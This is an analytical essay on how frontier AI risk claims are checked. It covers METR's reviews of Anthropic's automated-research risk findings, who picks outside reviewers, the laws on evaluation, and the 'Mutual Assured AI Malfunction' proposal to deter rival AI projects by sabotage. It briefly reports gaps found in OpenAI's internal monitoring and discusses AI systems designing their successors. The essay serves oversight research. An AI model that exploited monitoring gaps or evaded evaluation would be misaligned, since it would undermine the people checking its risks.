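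In a section of that report on models that could automate research, Anthropic claimed that the risk of this causing a catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

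METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on the survey questions, an internal review, some results of internal monitoring, and summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with staff. It found that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance". Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 45 per cent would therefore have given the same answers as fifteen who thought it was zero.

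Five employees initially gave more worrying answers. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify, so the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the survey to rule the danger in or out. METR objected more broadly that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI might greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

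METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. The argument from public use resembles the reasoning that failed with the Nimrod, but it is stronger. A model that could do researchers' jobs would probably have been seen doing so in many places, whereas a dangerous pipe can go decades without causing harm. But evidence from public use arrives only after release, so it can't justify releasing the model.

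METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey and add the word "modest" to its description of the question, so it wrote a second review that assumed these changes. The changes would not fix the most serious weaknesses, including the 50 per cent answer.

By August, Anthropic had a warning threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and it said its models had not reached that threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

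METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The range is too wide to show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it gives little support to a claim that it had not.

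### Who chooses the reviewers and what they may do

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside reviewers, and the terms vary a good deal:

| Reviewer | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's February report | The report and selected internal material | Anthropic could veto the review |
| METR staff inside Anthropic since October 2026 | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
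| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A narrow review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI's outside testers in 2025 | Early and near-final versions of GPT-5, some without safeguards | Testers needed approval for work done before release, but not for independent tests of the released model |

Outside reviewers cannot stop a release under the terms that NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports for Anthropic's newer partnerships, or under those that the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports for OpenAI. A company can also decline a review. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

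METR pays for its own work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that it is funded by donations but gets free use of models from the companies it studies. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is also bringing in the consulting company Accenture and will fund its evaluation work directly. More than 100 researchers have signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies and take no payment that depends on their findings.

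Those rules would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. But an unpaid reviewer may still want to be invited back, and will be less free to criticise the company if it chooses the reviewers. Anthropic says that money for evaluation should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. If the fund also assigned the reviewers, they would not depend on the company for pay or future invitations.

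Giving outside reviewers access can be useful even if they have no power over releases. In October 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that an outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps, and OpenAI has widened the monitoring's coverage.

### What the law requires

Current laws require developers to assess their models but mostly let them decide whether to seek outside review. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part, though they can comply by stating that none did.

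The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and reduce serious risks. Developers who sign a voluntary code also commit to outside evaluation, with exceptions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers, appoint independent experts to examine a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

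Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals that would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. None had become law by early December.

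### Cost, secrecy and speed

Reviews are expensive. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on their reviews over five years. Money alone doesn't guarantee a good review, as the Nimrod case showed. It can also fund what the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Some of the most useful improvements cost almost nothing. Anthropic, for example, could have added "less than 1 per cent" to the possible answers in its survey.

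Secrecy is a more serious objection. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to speed up their own work. Confidential information can also leak through reviewers. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

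These are good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, but not from a trusted reviewer. METR could state whether its findings depended on removed material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A second reviewer with the same access, working independently, would give readers a better reason to trust the findings.

Developers also object that review slows them down, but so far reviews have mostly lagged behind development. The August report covered models as they stood on 15 July, and METR's review of its research section appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. If Anthropic now progresses twice as fast as it used to, a four-month delay leaves a review as out of date as an eight-month delay did before.

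Reviewers could work faster by examining the argument in advance and checking only the new evidence for each model. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report made this possible in principle. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that the report's conclusions would also hold for future models within a stated scope. A developer who defines that scope precisely, for example by setting a maximum test score, can release a similar model without waiting for a full review. A model outside the scope would need a new safety case before release.

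## The claim that sabotage could stop a dangerous AI project

An outside reviewer sees what a developer agrees to show. A government worried about an AI project in a rival country usually sees much less and cannot regulate the project. Some strategists think the government could threaten to disable it instead. Such a threat depends on the military claim that an attack would hit its targets and on the claim about AI that losing them would hold the project back.

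*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known version of this claim. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that alone had it might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, and that everyone would be in danger if that state lost control of it. They conclude that rivals would disable the project rather than wait.

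In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a stand-off they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance is met with preventive sabotage". The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. They deny advocating attacks. They hope that no state will make such a bid, because each knows its own project is vulnerable.

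Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear whether this is a prediction or a recommendation. It is partly both. Replying to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) predict that states will have strong reasons to threaten sabotage whatever anyone advises, and they recommend making the threats safer through inspections, talks about limits and gradual responses.

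For the threat to be as good as its supporters think, five things must hold:

1. The threatening state notices the dangerous project in time.
2. It knows where the essential parts are.
3. An attack delays the project long enough to matter.
4. The rival cannot simply move the work or rebuild.
5. The conflict stays limited.

### Noticing in time

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design their successors. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a paper for the research institute RAND, that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue that a rival can approach superintelligence in steps, none large enough to justify a war.

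Evidence from 2026 supports the critics. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would not have that kind of access when judging how close a rival was to full autonomy.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold adds that spies may focus on chips and data centres, which are relatively easy to track, and miss a new algorithm, which can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply built R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold also worries that American analysts could see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for dominance.

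An invented example shows how common such false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival starts a recursion. An intelligence service raises the alarm in 80 per cent of the years when this happens and in 10 per cent of the years when it doesn't. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

Reducing the false alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise this to 0.81, which is a strong argument for the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja want. Arnold objects that the AI-assisted tools for these inspections don't exist yet, and Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that early work on verification looks promising.

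States may also have too little time to act. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line would give states more time to respond, but crossing it would be harder to distinguish from ordinary research, so false alarms would be more common.

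### Finding the project and delaying it

Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja add that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They give no measurements, though the claim is plausible for the biggest sites. But satellite pictures don't show what the computers inside are doing. And, as with the missiles in Cuba, an attacker can't tell from a list of known targets whether there are others.

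Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have a narrower aim, to disrupt one project that depends on a huge concentration of computing power. Sabotage would be closer to the task Mazarr describes if a developer could spread the work over many smaller sites, which Wildeford and Delaney think distributed training is making easier. In a comment on their article, a defender of the proposal accepts that AI projects could become less vulnerable and suggests that states might agree to keep their computers concentrated.

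RAND's strategists recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. If governments take this advice, sabotage will become less feasible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that partial hardening could be dangerous, because if projects could resist every kind of sabotage except missiles, a worried rival would have no milder threat to make.

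In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the strikes knocked some American military systems offline. They show that data centres are vulnerable, but interrupting a service is much easier than stopping a research project. A developer may have copies of a model's weights elsewhere, and nobody can destroy weights that a company has already published.

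Sabotage alone can produce a balance only if the delay roughly matches the leader's advantage, which nobody could arrange with any confidence. Otherwise both sides have to agree to hold back. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. If an attack delayed a leader with that advantage by three months, the leader would still be three months ahead. If it delayed the leader by nine months, the attacker would be three months ahead, and the victim would have the same reason to strike that the attacker had before.

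Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. But the developers of Intelligence Rising, a war game about advanced AI that academics have run since 2019, report that disruptions to the chip supply in the game slowed progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable. This is weak evidence about real factories, because a game's rules partly determine its results. The dispute over Fordow is a better warning, since it shows that experts can agree a site is badly damaged and still disagree about how long the programme will take to recover.

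### Keeping the conflict limited

In 2018 the American government declared that it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China would have to consider this before sabotaging an American AI project, and might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same policy to argue that red lines needn't be precise. They write that no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response. They are probably right that a vague threat can deter, but a threat that protects the power grid may also protect data centres, which would make the sabotage their own proposal relies on less likely.

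They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons. That action looked fairly contained when they wrote in September 2025, but five months later the United States and Israel began a full-scale war with Iran.

The idea has since moved closer to official debate. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, published *Superpowers and AGI*. He wrote that if China were about to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human reasoning, the United States should consider sabotage and, as the most dangerous option, military strikes. TechRadar quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes left it to government agencies to work out which facilities they would have to hit,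 so the report does not establish that sabotage or strikes are feasible.

*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and pointed out that both countries are nuclear powers. The editorial is poor evidence of what China's leaders would do, since they would probably denounce the threat in public whether or not it worked. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to become more accepting of sabotage as self-defence, but the editorial shows no sign of that.

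They are more likely to be right that fear of sabotage can deter a state even if it could never prove who was responsible. Attribution matters more for limiting the conflict afterwards, because a government might retaliate against the wrong country. In one RAND crisis exercise, participants learned only after about a week of game time that a cyberattack had come from AI agents that nobody controlled.

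### How likely must success be?

A threat can deter even if it would probably fail. Suppose the rival can either race or develop AI more slowly in a way that nobody would attack. Compared with the slower route, racing gains G if nobody stops it and loses C if somebody does. If s is the chance of being stopped, the rival should not race when sC > (1 − s)G, which means

s > G / (G + C).

If G is 40 and C is 100, the rival should hold back when s is above 29 per cent. Suppose the threatening state has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the first four conditions, given that it has met the earlier ones. If it always attacks after an alarm, its chance of stopping the project is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. That is enough to deter the rival if the rival is at least 70 per cent sure that an attack would follow an alarm (0.29/0.41).

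Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, object that a state loses about as much by abandoning a project as by having it sabotaged. C is then zero, so the rival should race if it has any chance of succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threatening state can target only the riskiest methods, leaving the rival free to use safer ones, and that a state that races anyway must spend heavily on protection. This is a good answer if the rival trusts the threatening state not to sabotage a safer project.

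After an alarm, the threatening state has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the three remaining conditions before escalation, and so about a 51 per cent chance of meeting all three (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If only 30 per cent of alarms are real, an attack has a 15 per cent chance of stopping a real recursion. With the better monitoring, the chance is 41 per cent.

Suppose the state thinks the benefit of stopping a recursion is twice the harm of a failed or mistaken attack. Its action threshold is then one third, so it should attack only if its monitoring is good. If it thinks the harm is twice the benefit, perhaps because of the risk of nuclear war, the threshold is two thirds. It should then not attack even if its monitoring is good, so its threat to attack would be a bluff.

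A war could start because the two governments use different numbers. For example, American officials might race because they assume China's threshold is two thirds, when it is really one third. Arnold describes a worse possibility, in which each side tries to attack first because it expects the other to attack.

A threat to attack an AI project is more credible if leaders believe AI will bring a decisive military advantage, but that belief also makes war more likely. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the factors that might lead a state to strike. A RAND paper quoted in Import AI finds the danger greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and "decisive military advantages". Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive too gradually and unevenly to give anyone such an advantage, and that neither government currently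 expects one. If he is right, preventive war is less of a concern, but a threat to start one is also less credible.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. When the United States and China play the game once, they sabotage each other. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction that states will be tempted by sabotage, but not their hope that the threat alone will be enough.

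### Tests that need no attack

A government could test its ability to notice a dangerous project on its own territory. With the developers' consent, officials could choose some data centres that train leading models and some that run ordinary services. Analysts using only outside information would estimate the probability that each site was training a leading model. Officials would then compare the analysts' scores with those of guesses based on size alone, to see whether the analysts knew anything useful and how often they raised false alarms. Some of the developers should try to mislead the analysts, as a rival would.

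A developer could also measure recovery time by switching off one site in a planned drill and timing how long its staff took to resume the work elsewhere. Amazon and its customers may have records of how they recovered in March 2026. The results would be better than a guess, though they would apply only loosely to Chinese projects.

War games can test how people respond to threats. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in the game Intelligence Rising, governments that were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the frontrunner. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's own exercises, in which participants work through an AI crisis in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor.

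Such games are useful for comparing policies, but they can't show how often real governments would attack, because the players know that nobody will die. Researchers could randomly assign half the groups a precise red line and the other half a vague one, then count the attacks. This would test Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that ambiguity can be an asset. If the true attack rates were 10 and 30 per cent, researchers would need a little over 60 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.
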